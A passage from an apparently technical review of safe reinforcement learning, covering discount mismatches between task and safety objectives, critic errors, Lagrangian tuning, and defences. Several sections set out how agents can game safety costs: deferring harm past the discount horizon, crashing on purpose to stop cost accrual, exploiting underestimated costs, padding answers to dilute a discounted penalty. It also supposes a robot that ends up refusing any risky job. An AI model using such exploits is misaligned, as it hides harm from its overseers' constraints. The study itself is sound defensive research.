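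A designer could also combine a discounted task reward with the average safety cost per step. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* analysed this kind of mixture before the 1994 theorem, and found that randomised stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones and non-stationary policies can outperform both. But an optimal policy may not exist. If delaying the switch to safe behaviour by one more step always gains a little task reward, there is no best time to switch, because a finite delay doesn't change the average cost over an endless run. Feinberg and Shwartz point out that a second discount close to 1 expresses much the same long-term goal, and finite problems with two discounts always have an optimal policy.

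### The best policy that ignores the time

A designer may still want a stationary policy, which is easier to store and test. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) give a method for finding the best stationary policy that involves no randomness when the objective and the constraints have several discounts. They turn the search into a mixed integer programme, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can handle many such problems, though solving time may grow very quickly with problem size. Dolgov and Durfee say nobody had previously identified a computationally feasible algorithm for the task.

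Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show that stationary policies have a cost even when both objectives reward exactly the same things. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. If they renovate, each pays 1 million that year and earns 6 million in every later year. Alice's discount is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. An agent that acts for both tries to maximise the sum of their discounted payoffs:

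| Policy | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never renovate | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |
| Renovate at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait two years, then renovate | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Renovate with probability 1/4 each year | 10.00 | 3.67 | 13.67 |

Waiting two years before renovating is best, but a stationary policy cannot do this because its choices don't depend on how much time has passed. Choosing at random each year whether to renovate spreads the possible renovation date over several years and recovers a little of the loss. (The paper swaps the probabilities of renovating and waiting, but its total of 13.67 matches the policy in the table.) An agent that replans every year would always decide to wait two more years, so it would never renovate.

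Bahmani and colleagues prove that some optimal policy needs only the current state and a count of steps, which is consistent with the 1994 theorem. They add that an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time if the discounts are not too close together. Their measure of closeness is $1/(\gamma_c/\gamma - 1)$, which is about 110 for discounts of 0.999 and 0.99.

By contrast, it is NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy reaches a given total, so no known algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every problem. This holds even with only two discounts, whether the two parties' rewards are identical or exactly opposite. Requiring a stationary policy therefore makes the exact problem harder and the answer worse. The result also covers a task reward minus a fixed weight times a safety cost, because a designer can build the weight into the rewards, but it does not cover a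 limit on the safety cost.

These complexity results concern small models with known probabilities. A neural network won't find the exact optimum in either class, but giving it the step number as an extra input adds almost no computation.

### Why no fixed weighting works

Adding up two values may look like an arbitrary choice, and perhaps some cleverer combination would make a stationary policy optimal. Pitis shows that this is impossible under four conditions on the combined preference:

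- It obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which an agent maximises an expected value. One of these is continuity, which means that a strict preference survives a small enough chance of something worse.
- It is dynamically consistent, so that the agent's preference today about what to do tomorrow is the same as its preference tomorrow.
- It satisfies Pareto indifference. If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preference is too.
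- It exists for every possible set of objectives, and each objective can make a difference to it.

The objectives themselves must satisfy the first two conditions. If their discounts can take any values, no combined preference that depends only on the current state and the future satisfies all four conditions.

The proof compares two ways of calculating the combined value. The first and third conditions imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with constant weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The first two conditions imply, by an earlier theorem of Pitis's, that the combined value satisfies a Bellman equation with some discount $\gamma_\Sigma$.

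Suppose the agent has chosen its next action and is comparing two policies to follow afterwards. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between these policies under each objective, measured from the next step. The current rewards are the same in both cases and cancel out. Splitting the value into objectives first and then looking one step ahead gives a combined difference of

$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$$

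Looking ahead first and then splitting gives

$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

The two results must be equal for every pair of policies. Because the objectives can be chosen freely, Pitis can construct a pair with $\Delta_2 = 0$ and $\Delta_1 \neq 0$ by randomizing between two policies so that the mixture has the same value as a third policy under the second objective. That pair forces $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$. A similar pair with the roles reversed forces $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$, so the discounts must be equal.

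The theorem shows which property each common method gives up. An agent that resets the weight on risk in every state gives up dynamic consistency. A single critic with one discount gives up Pareto indifference, because it can give different scores to two plans that have the same task value and the same risk when each quantity is computed with its own discount. Strict priority for safety gives up continuity, since no gain in the task can outweigh even a tiny rise in risk. But it keeps dynamic consistency, which is why it can have an optimal stationary policy at any pair of discounts.

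*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a related argument. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, some stationary policy always maximises its discounted sum. So no such reward can express an objective that only a non-stationary policy can maximise. Some objectives with equal discounts can't be expressed this way either, if the best choice depends on how much of each reward the agent has already received.

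### Carrying the weights along

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. The agent stores one number $y_i$ for each objective, starting at 1, and updates it after every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

It then multiplies objective $i$'s original weight by $y_i$. In the play-and-work example with $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 0.56 after one step. Play is now worth 0.28 and work 0.3, so the agent switches to work and keeps working from then on.

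With constant discounts, $y_i$ is $(\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma)^t$, which contains the same information as the step number. Pitis's version is more general because it also allows discounts that depend on the state and action. It needs only one number per objective, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

The theory doesn't specify $\gamma_\Sigma$. It could be the largest of the discounts, or it could change at each step so that the weights always add up to 1. This choice rescales all the weights together, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent prefers at a given point, but it does affect comparisons between different histories. Pitis regards the choice as a question of values that the mathematics can't settle. In practice, with $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.99$ and a safety discount of 0.999, the safety weight grows to 8,500 after 1,000 steps, which could easily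 destabilise a neural network. With $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.999$, the safety weight stays at 1 and the task weight shrinks instead.

Pitis supports the remedy with proofs and worked examples but doesn't test it on trained agents. The closest experimental evidence is Moghimi and colleagues' Atari agent, whose corrected weights are Pitis's weights scaled to sum to 1. But all of the agent's discounts applied to the same game score, so its good results don't show how well the remedy would work with a task reward and a separate safety cost.

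When every discount applies to the same reward, a single discount that changes over time can replace the mixture. In the hotel example, this discount is 0.5 for the first step, then 0.56, then 0.6, rising towards Alice's 0.67. Moghimi and colleagues show that, in general, the effective discount of such a mixture approaches the largest discount in it.

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, provide learning theory for problems of this kind. Their discounts can vary with time and with each transition, and can occasionally exceed 1, as long as the total discount weight over any future stays bounded. They prove that there is an optimal deterministic policy, with a separate rule for each time step, and that a version of Q-learning converges.

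A task reward and a safety cost with different discounts also fit this framework if the larger discount applies to both and the signal with the smaller discount gets less weight over time. Using the smaller discount for both would make one reward grow without limit, and the theory requires bounded rewards. In Chen and Allen's grid experiment, ordinary Q-learning failed and their version found the best routes. However, the grid itself changed over time, so Q-learning's failure is not evidence about discounts.

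### Should the first moment decide?

An agent that follows Pitis's weights never departs from its original plan, which, as Pitis himself points out, isn't obviously a good thing. The economists John Ferejohn and Talbot Page showed in 1978 that, under mild assumptions, dynamic consistency makes the preferences at the first moment determine all later choices. The agent at step 1,000 must act on the weights from step 0, even if the people it serves now want something else.

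For a safety objective, the consequences depend on which horizon is longer. If the task discount is 0.99 and the safety discount is 0.999, the weight on safety relative to the task reward is 8,500 times higher after 1,000 steps than at the start. A robot in long service would eventually refuse any job that carried the slightest risk. If the safety discount is 0.9 instead, the robot would ignore risk within a hundred steps or so. People near the robot at step 1,000 would have little reason to accept either weighting.

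Treating every moment as a separate person with a say doesn't fully solve the problem. There are infinitely many moments, so their weights have to shrink for the total to stay finite, and some finite stretch at the beginning still determines the outcome. Another approach is to choose the policy with the best average value over all the states it visits in the long run. In the example, that policy is to always work. But playing once at the start would benefit the first moment and harm no later one, so always working gives up a benefit without gaining anything.

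Pitis proposes two compromises, both based on a discounting agent caring very little about the distant future. In the example, playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth about 3.09, more than the best stationary policy, whatever happens afterwards. The agent could therefore follow its plan for $N$ steps and then reset the weights, so that it plays once every $N$ steps.

The other compromise is historical discounting, in which old weights fade gradually:

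$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that objective $i$ would get from the agent's preferences at the current step alone. At $\eta = 1$, the agent always follows its preferences from the first step, and at $\eta = 0$, it starts afresh at every step. With $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$, any $\eta$ between 0.9 and 1 gives the best plan in the example, which is to play once and then always work.

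Pitis also tried a case in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing constant play and comes to value play once every ten steps. The last column shows how good the outcome is by the standards of the first moment:

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value to the first moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
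| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At $\eta = 0.98$, the first moment loses almost nothing and later preferences still take effect in the end.

Historical discounting would also keep the weight on safety relative to the task within bounds. With discounts of 0.99 for the task and 0.999 for safety, equal starting weights, $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.999$ and $\eta = 0.98$, this relative weight levels off at 1.44 times its starting value. The method works less well for a short safety horizon. With a safety discount of 0.9 and $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.99$, the relative weight still falls to 18% of its starting value. Slow fading also delays corrections. If people decide to raise the relative weight, an agent with $\eta = 0.98$ takes about 34 steps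 to move halfway to the new value. A designer would probably want such a change to take effect at once, and could overwrite the stored weight.

### When the difference does little harm

With equal discounts, the relative weight of the two objectives never changes and the problem disappears. Short episodes can also make the problem mild. With a task discount of 0.99 and a safety discount of 0.999, the relative weight of safety rises by only 16% over 16 steps. But with a safety discount of 0.9, it falls by 78% over the same period, so whether an episode is short enough depends on the gap between the discounts. The changing weight also doesn't matter if the same action is best for both objectives in every state.

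Another way to avoid the problem is to turn the safety value into a penalty on each step's reward, as attainable utility preservation does with its auxiliary values. If the safety critic stays fixed, the blended reward depends only on the current state and action, and the agent discounts it at a single rate. A stationary policy is then optimal for that reward, whatever discount factor the safety critic uses. This guarantee weakens if the critic keeps learning from the agent's changing behaviour, because the reward then changes as the critic does.

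A safety rule that applies separately in every state may also remove the difficulty. With an action mask based on a fixed safety critic, for example, only the task's discount affects the choice among the allowed actions. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* notes that constraints which must hold at every step can often be understood as a set of safe actions for each state and time.

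When the limits apply to *future* cost, a stationary policy may not be best, even with equal discounts. In the paper's example, an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability and then always moves to state C. There it can do nothing, or take an action that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The expected future cost must be 0 in A but may be up to 1 in B and C. A stationary policy must behave the same way in C wherever the agent started, so it can never take the rewarding action. A policy with memory can take it only after B, and earns $\gamma/2$ on average.

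As with the hotel, finding even an approximately best stationary policy for such problems is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with memory. The agent stores two numbers rather than its whole history: the expected reward and the expected cost it should still accumulate. It updates both after every step.

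## How do the two objectives drift apart, and how can the safety measure be gamed?

A safety objective can stop tracking real danger even when the policy isn't gaming it. For example, the safety critic's estimates may reflect an older policy, or the critic may discount costs that the budget counts in full. Gaming arises separately, because task training favours any behaviour that earns reward without raising the measured cost, including behaviour that causes harm the measure misses.

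### Stale critics

A safety critic estimates the danger of following a particular policy, so each policy update leaves its estimates slightly out of date. Suppose a robot learns to move faster and its chance of failure rises from 0.1% to 0.5% per step. At a safety discount of 0.99, its true discounted risk rises from 0.09 to 0.33, but the critic's estimate rises only gradually. With exact one-step updates, each update multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma_c(1-p)$, where $p$ is the new chance of failure per step. Halving the error takes about 6 updates at a discount of 0.9, 46 at 0.99 and 115 at 0.999. So although a longer safety horizon gives earlier warnings about a fixed policy, it also makes the critic slower to adjust when the policy changes.

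The training data also go out of date. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) trained several off-policy agents for a million steps with a memory of 50,000 steps. By the end, 95% of the agents' experience had left the memory, probably including most of their early accidents. A larger memory would keep those accidents but would also mix in states from many old policies. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) stores up to a million steps and reduces this problem by computing each critic target with an action from the current policy.

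*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar forgetting in networks that learn a separate multiplier for every state. When the policy changes, so do the data, and the network can lose valid penalties for states that are still hazardous.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an early version of the method stored demonstrations in the same memory as ordinary experience. Once the memory was full, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, which caused the agent's performance on the true objective to fall back towards that of an unconstrained agent. Storing the demonstrations in a separate, protected memory fixed this completely.

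### A discounted critic and an undiscounted budget

Benchmarks often set the budget on an episode's total cost, while the critics learn a discounted cost. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) develops its theory without discounting but uses a discount factor of 0.99 in its experiments to match its baselines.

Li and colleagues convert the budget $b$ into the critic's units. For episodes of $H$ steps, the converted budget is

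$$h = \frac{1-\gamma^H}{(1-\gamma)H}\,b$$

With 1,000 steps and a discount of 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 2.5. This conversion is correct only if the cost arrives evenly. The table shows three episodes, each with a total cost of 25.

| When the cost occurs | Discounted cost from the start | Share of the converted budget |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 steps | 2.5 | 100% |
| In the first 100 steps | 15.8 | 634% |
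| In the last 100 steps | 0.002 | 0.07% |

Li and colleagues present the formula as a rough calibration. They adjust the multiplier using the average raw cost of up to ten recent episodes instead, so errors in the critic don't affect it directly. But the critic still determines which actions the multiplier penalises. If an early decision causes heavy costs at the end of the episode, the multiplier will rise, but training will put almost no pressure on the policy to change that decision.

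The method kept its average final cost within budget on all seven simulated tasks. Six of them penalise excessive speed, a cost that follows the action almost immediately, so they aren't a hard test of the mismatch. In episodes of limited length, setting the cost discount to 1 removes the mismatch but weakens the theoretical guarantees.

### A multiplier that reacts late

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats training as a control loop. The usual multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the cost then overshoots.

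In a simple model, the cost falls each round by a tenth of the amount by which the multiplier exceeds its correct level, and the multiplier then rises by a tenth of the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The cost swings above and below the limit about every 63 rounds, and the swings never die out. The agent is therefore over its limit half the time, even though its average cost equals the limit.

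Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to its rate of change. In the model, adding the current excess cost alone shrinks the swings to about 2.5% of their original size within 70 rounds. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Both the ordinary update and the one with the two extra terms are special cases of this controller. In simulated tasks, it reduced oscillation and outperformed existing methods.

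Tuning the ordinary multiplier update has limited benefit. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used benchmark, a high learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation, while a low one slows training. Some delay is also unavoidable when the multiplier depends on complete episodes. In most of Li and colleagues' tasks, the policy receives about 1,000 updates between multiplier updates, and the cost data are about 5,000 steps old on average.

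Their remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that makes the penalty depend on each action's own estimated cost $Q_c$ as well as on the multiplier $\lambda$. The weight on cost is

$$\rho\,\max\big(0,\; Q_c - h + \lambda/\rho\big)$$

where $\rho$ sets how sharply the penalty grows. With $h = 2.5$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, an action with an estimated cost of 1.5 or less has no penalty. The weight is 0.1 at a cost of 2.5 and 0.3 at a cost of 4.5. An ordinary multiplier would apply the same weight of 0.1 to all three. The policy can thus respond to a very costly action before the multiplier has caught up, provided that the critic recognises the action as costly.

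A fixed multiplier can't oscillate. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used one in their own method after an adaptive multiplier proved unstable in a test with one random seed, but they had to set it by hand, at roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation tasks and 20 to 30 for speed-limited ones.

### Conflicting gradients

Near a safety limit, the policy change that raises reward fastest often raises cost too. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a conflict as a positive inner product between the gradients of reward and cost. Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a reward gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a cost gradient of $(1, 0)$. A step of size 0.1 along the reward gradient raises reward by 0.5 and cost by 0.2.

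A common fix removes the part of the reward gradient that points along the cost gradient. That leaves $(0, 1)$, so the same step size raises reward by 0.1 without changing the cost. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses projections like this when the reward and safety gradients are at least 90 degrees apart. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to the actions the agent tries while collecting data.

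The repair depends on an accurate cost gradient, and a short safety horizon can distort that gradient. Suppose the first parameter affects a cost of 5 that arrives after 50 steps, while the second affects an immediate cost of 1. The undiscounted cost gradient is $(5, 1)$, but at a safety discount of 0.9 it becomes $(0.026, 1)$. Removing the discounted gradient's direction from the reward gradient leaves about $(1.97, -0.05)$. A step in this new direction doesn't change the discounted cost but raises the undiscounted cost 89% as fast as the original step.

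In some tasks, adjusting the gradients is unlikely to help much. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on PointGoal1, in which a simulated robot drives to goals among hazards with a cost budget of 25. Three methods had returns of about 25, but their average costs were 47 to 52. CPO's average cost was only 19, but its return fell to 2.9. They suggest this may be because the hazards lie where the robot has to go. But on walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods became safe without losing their return.

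### Meeting the limit and still causing harm

CPO's result on PointGoal1 also shows that an agent can meet its cost budget and still do a lot of harm. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. For CPO this average was 139, more than five times the budget. The worst tenth of episodes therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost, while the others averaged about 6.

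They then tried to fix the problem with four kinds of stronger constraint:

- a worst-case safety critic that decides when the agent may pursue reward
- a count of the remaining budget as an extra input
- a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes
- a critic that predicts the whole range of possible costs

Across 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and a similar task, tighter constraints drove the return towards zero without bringing the worst episodes within budget. On PointGoal1, the average cost of those episodes stayed above about 130.

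These results don't suggest that CPO gamed its limit, since an agent that did so would normally earn more reward than this. The limit applied to average cost, which was low. *TAP* (2026) reports a related failure in language-model agents trained without a cost limit. Acting without checking first was harmful only in a risky version of the task, which came up in about 10% of episodes. Skipping the check earned more reward on average, so training made the agents less careful. On one benchmark, they ended up causing harm in almost every risky episode.

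A total cost can also hide how unsafe steps are spread over an episode. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. This suits hazards that get worse with exposure, such as heat, but is less suited to collisions, because three separate crashes may be worse than one long scrape. An agent could game this measure by briefly leaving the danger zone to restart the count.

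### Moving harm beyond the horizon

A discounted safety cost gives the agent a reason to delay harm, even if the delay makes it worse. Suppose a robot has three options:

| Option | Task value | Safety cost | Delay | Cost discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Defer | 9 | 3 | 200 steps | 0.40 |
| Careful | 5 | 0 | – | 0 |

With undiscounted costs, the robot would rush when the multiplier was below 5 and be careful above that. It would never defer, because deferring has a lower task value and a higher cost than rushing. But at a discount of 0.99, it rushes only when the multiplier is below 1.7 and defers when it is between 1.7 and about 10.

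Now suppose the multiplier responds to the undiscounted cost of complete episodes. That cost triples when the multiplier passes 1.7, and the multiplier keeps rising. For a long time, this only strengthens the robot's preference for deferring over rushing. At a discount of 0.99, the multiplier eventually rises far enough to make the robot careful. At a discount of 0.9, it would have to reach nearly two billion, and any practical cap would stop it long before then.

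This exploit needs only the safety discount, unlike the postponement that arises from two different discounts. The incentive follows from the arithmetic, but showing that trained agents act on it is harder. Tetteh and Fleming's agents learned from discounted costs, but the experiments didn't vary the discount by itself, so they can't show whether any agent learned to delay harm. A convincing test would change only the safety discount and record when the costs occur.

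### Ending the episode early

If a crash ends the episode, it also ends the cost. Suppose a robot can work fast, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.05 per step, or carefully, for a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0.025. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, the budget is 25, and a crash adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode. These are the totals for three policies:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
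| Work fast throughout | 1,000 | 50 |
| Work carefully throughout | 200 | 25 |
| Work fast for 480 steps, then crash on purpose | 480 | 25 |

The deliberate crash keeps the robot within its budget and earns more than twice as much reward as careful work. The critic's training target creates the same incentive because its factor $(1-d_t)$ removes all future cost when the episode ends.

One fix is to assign a crash a cost larger than the whole budget, such as 26. This works if the limit applies to the undiscounted total. But with a safety discount of 0.99, a crash cost of 26 at step 480 adds only 0.21 to the discounted cost from the start. *HASARD* has a stricter option that ends the episode at the first violation, withholds all of the episode's reward and adds a large cost, so an agent can't keep the reward it earned before a deliberate crash.

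Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use termination in a different way. Their method has no cost limit. Instead, a violation of size $c$ multiplies the reward at that step, and all later reward, by a continuation probability

$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale that the designer sets. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a violation of size 1, $\alpha$ is 0.41, so the agent loses 59% of its remaining value. In effect, a violation shortens the horizon of the task reward. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, and this matters. If an agent expected a future return of −10, a violation would improve it to −4.1.

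The simulator keeps running after a violation, so the termination exists only in the objective. Milosevic and colleagues compare two ways of defining it. With an absorbing state, the agent is treated as making no further decisions. With virtual termination, the agent keeps making decisions, but later rewards count for less. Both definitions weight the rewards identically, but they differ in how they treat a second term in the objective, which penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy. An absorbing state also ends this penalty, so the agent can avoid future penalties by violating a constraint.

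In a small worked example, the agent at each step either continues and earns a reward of 0.4, or takes an action that counts as certain termination and earns nothing. The reference policy chooses between the two at random. A policy that always continues incurs a penalty of 0.69 per step for differing from the reference, which is more than its reward. With an absorbing state and a discount of 0.9, the best policy continues with probability 0.707 and lasts 3.4 steps on average. Standard software leaves out a constant part of the penalty, which is harmless in ordinary problems. Here, the omission raises the best policy's probability of continuing to 0.984, so it lasts about 62 steps.

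This proof covers a toy problem. In the simulated robot tasks, leaving out the constant gave a higher return in five of eight cases, so the exact objective had no clear practical advantage.

The method's effect on safety varied greatly between tasks. On HalfCheetah, a speed-limited running task, an unconstrained agent had a cost of 979, and the two versions of the method reduced this to 1.6 and 0.2. But on a version of PointGoal, their costs were 59.6 and 57.6, slightly higher than the unconstrained agent's 56.5 and more than twice the benchmark's limit of 25. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that the scale needs tuning for each environment, since the objective doesn't target a particular limit.

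### Errors in the learned cost

A policy that selects actions with low predicted cost will also favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.054 on average. With 1,000 actions, it will be about 0.003. Even though the critic's estimates are correct on average across all actions, the estimate for the chosen action tends to be too low, and the gap grows as the agent searches more thoroughly.

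Simsir and colleagues saw an extreme case in one of their comparison methods, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. The true discounted cost had to lie between 0 and 100, but the critic's estimate fell to about −800 and the agent's return collapsed. The policy was minimising the predicted cost, and nothing kept that prediction above zero. Setting a floor of zero on the estimate prevented the collapse, but a floor would not correct errors within the possible range, such as an estimate of 5 for a true cost of 50.

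*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction with this algorithm. An estimate that is too low becomes part of the training target for earlier states and actions, so the error spreads. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations and corrects the underestimation partly by adding an extra cost in dangerous regions.

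The problem is harder when the cost model has never encountered a type of harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe one has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a reward and cost of 1. The learned model predicts the reward correctly but predicts a cost of 0 for both, so the agent takes the unsafe action. The real cost exceeds the limit of zero, and the multiplier rises after every round. This never changes the agent's choice, because any multiplier times a predicted cost difference of zero is still zero. The paper presents this as a counterexample, not as observed behavior of a trained agent.

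### What a safety filter can hide

A filter that replaces unsafe actions can prevent violations while the policy behind it remains unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that substitute the nearest safe action. If the highest safe speed is 1, such a filter turns proposed speeds of 1.2 and 5 into 1, an effect the paper calls action aliasing. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor 1.2 over 5, and the violation count is zero either way. The difference between them matters if the filter fails, as the quadrotor that was never safe without its final layer illustrates.

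The effect on learning depends on how the designer trains the policy. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic learns from experience that all proposed speeds above 1 have the same value. If the designer instead builds the filter into the policy and calculates gradients through it, the gradient with respect to the proposed speed is exactly zero above 1, because a small change in the proposal doesn't change the final action.

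Markgraf and colleagues prove that both options have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. The usual repair is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. This penalty would be 20 times as large for a proposed speed of 5 as for 1.2. They designed a similar penalty for filters inside the policy, and with suitable repairs, putting the filter inside the policy matched or beat the other option in a range of environments.

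A record of the corrections would also be a useful safety measure. If violations stay at zero while the corrections grow, the policy is relying more on the filter.

### Defences and their limits

An undiscounted check on complete episodes is the simplest defence against a short safety horizon. It counts late costs in full and doesn't depend on the critic, but it needs many episodes to detect rare harm. If a serious failure happens in 5% of episodes, a window of ten episodes will contain none about 60% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a failure. The check also doesn't identify which action the agent should change, as the example with two actions shows, and it misses any harm after the episode ends.

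Milosevic and colleagues provide one such check. An evaluator calculates $e^{-\lambda C}$ for each run, where $C$ is its total undiscounted cost, and takes the average $S$. If every violation has a cost of 1, the chance of any violation during a run is at most

$$\frac{1-S}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $S = 0.97$, the chance is at most 5.1%. The bound is exact, but estimating $S$ from a few runs introduces error.

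Using several safety horizons at once would make it harder to hide harm by delaying it. In the three-option example, a second safety critic with a discount of 0.999 estimates the discounted harm at 2.46 for deferring and 1 for rushing. If the robot adds the two critics' estimates, it never chooses to defer. None of the studies of drift and gaming described here tests this defence. The long-horizon critic is also the slowest to adjust when the policy changes. Even at a discount of 0.999, harm 5,000 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight.

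*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) protects against a critic's errors with a conservative estimate. It trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their standard deviation to their average. The paper points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm if the ranking of actions stays right, while an underestimated cost can make the policy unsafe. Adding two standard deviations would more than make up for the underestimate with the ten equally risky actions, but it wouldn't be enough with 1,000. If the critics' training data contain no example of a certain harm, their estimates may also be wrong in the same way, which would leave the correction close to zero.

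Tangri and Calliess apply the same caution to the total cost of an episode. Their method, Canary, limits the probability of exceeding a cost limit, using a bound that holds for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. To guarantee a probability of at most 2%, the average cost has to be seven standard deviations below the limit. About two would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution, but they didn't. On one task, assuming a normal distribution would have understated the real rate of violations by a factor of about two million.

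The next table shows what this caution costs. Each cell gives the share of episodes over the limit, then the reward.

| Task | Canary | CPO | PPO without a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a limited battery | 0.2%, 81 | 3.0%, 203 | 69.4%, 1,321 |
| Driving among hazards | 1.1%, 4.0 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 51.2%, 69.0 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 1.6%, 0.67 | 4.1%, 0.96 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

Canary was the only method in the full comparison with an average rate below 2% on all three tasks. On the first task, it was ten times safer than required and earned less than half of CPO's reward.

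None of these defences helps if the cost signal leaves out the harm. Finding such an omission requires checking the signal against an independent record of what happened. In the cleaning gridworld, that check is possible because the designers know the true objective and never use it for training. The agent can raise its score by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. The constraint adds a cost of 1 for each step on which the agent covers dirt, and 1 at the last step if it is still carrying any. If the agent could put the dirt down one step earlier, it would avoid the final cost, and only a comparison with the true objective would reveal this.

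*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* recommends checking what share of real costs the cost model detects in the states the policy actually visits. This is hard to measure when harm is rare. If harm occurs at 0.1% of steps and the model misses half of it, a random sample of 1,000 steps will contain only 0.5 missed cases on average. Auditors would do better to start from accident reports, or to sample heavily from situations the policy has only recently begun visiting. They also need fresh episodes for every audit, because the old episodes become training data once a designer uses the findings to correct the cost model.

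## How are task and safety horizons separated in language models and robot models?

Reinforcement learning usually treats each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes as an action. Often another model scores the finished answer, and that score is the reward at the last token, with no discounting. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), for example, uses PPO with a discount factor of 1. A task critic and a safety critic would then both estimate rewards through the end of the answer, so a second discount factor could not lengthen either horizon.

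A lower safety discount factor would probably do harm here. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 1 at its last token and the safety discount factor is 0.99 per token. At the first token, the discounted cost is 0.37 for a 100-token answer and 0.007 for a 500-token one, so the model could make the discounted cost negligible by writing more. The discounted cost would also be smallest in the opening words, which usually determine whether a model refuses.

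In long tasks, the choice of discount factor can greatly change how much a delayed harm counts. Suppose an agent deletes a backup at its fifth tool call and needs it at its sixtieth. At the fifth call, the harm from losing the backup has 6% of its full weight with a discount factor of 0.95 per call, but 58% with 0.99. The discount factor also depends on the unit of time. If each call takes 400 tokens, 0.99 per call corresponds to about 0.999975 per token.

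Unequal discounts may also be less of a problem for a language model than for a stationary policy, because the model's input includes the conversation so far, which gives some indication of how many steps have passed. Training would still have to use the right weight for each step.

### Safe RLHF: two scores for one answer

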